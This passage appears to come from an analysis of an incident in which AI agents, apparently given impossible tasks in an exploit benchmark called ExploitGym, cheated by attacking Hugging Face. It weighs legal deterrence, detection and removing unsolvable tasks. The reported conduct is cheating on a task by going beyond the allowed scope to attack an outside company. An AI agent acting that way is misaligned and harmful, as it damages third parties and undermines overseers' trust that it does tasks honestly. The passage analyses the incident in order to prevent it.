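The law can still punish the company that runs the agents, which gives the company a reason to supervise them better. However, this deters carelessness rather than intentional attacks. Better detection also remains useful because defenders can still block the agents they notice.

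Hugging Face couldn't have known that OpenAI had given its agents impossible tasks. A list of people who might profit from attacking Hugging Face wouldn't have included those agents, so a company in its position has to plan for what agents can do. OpenAI had more information about what might motivate them. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the intended way, and removing the tasks that used those programs would have taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat.
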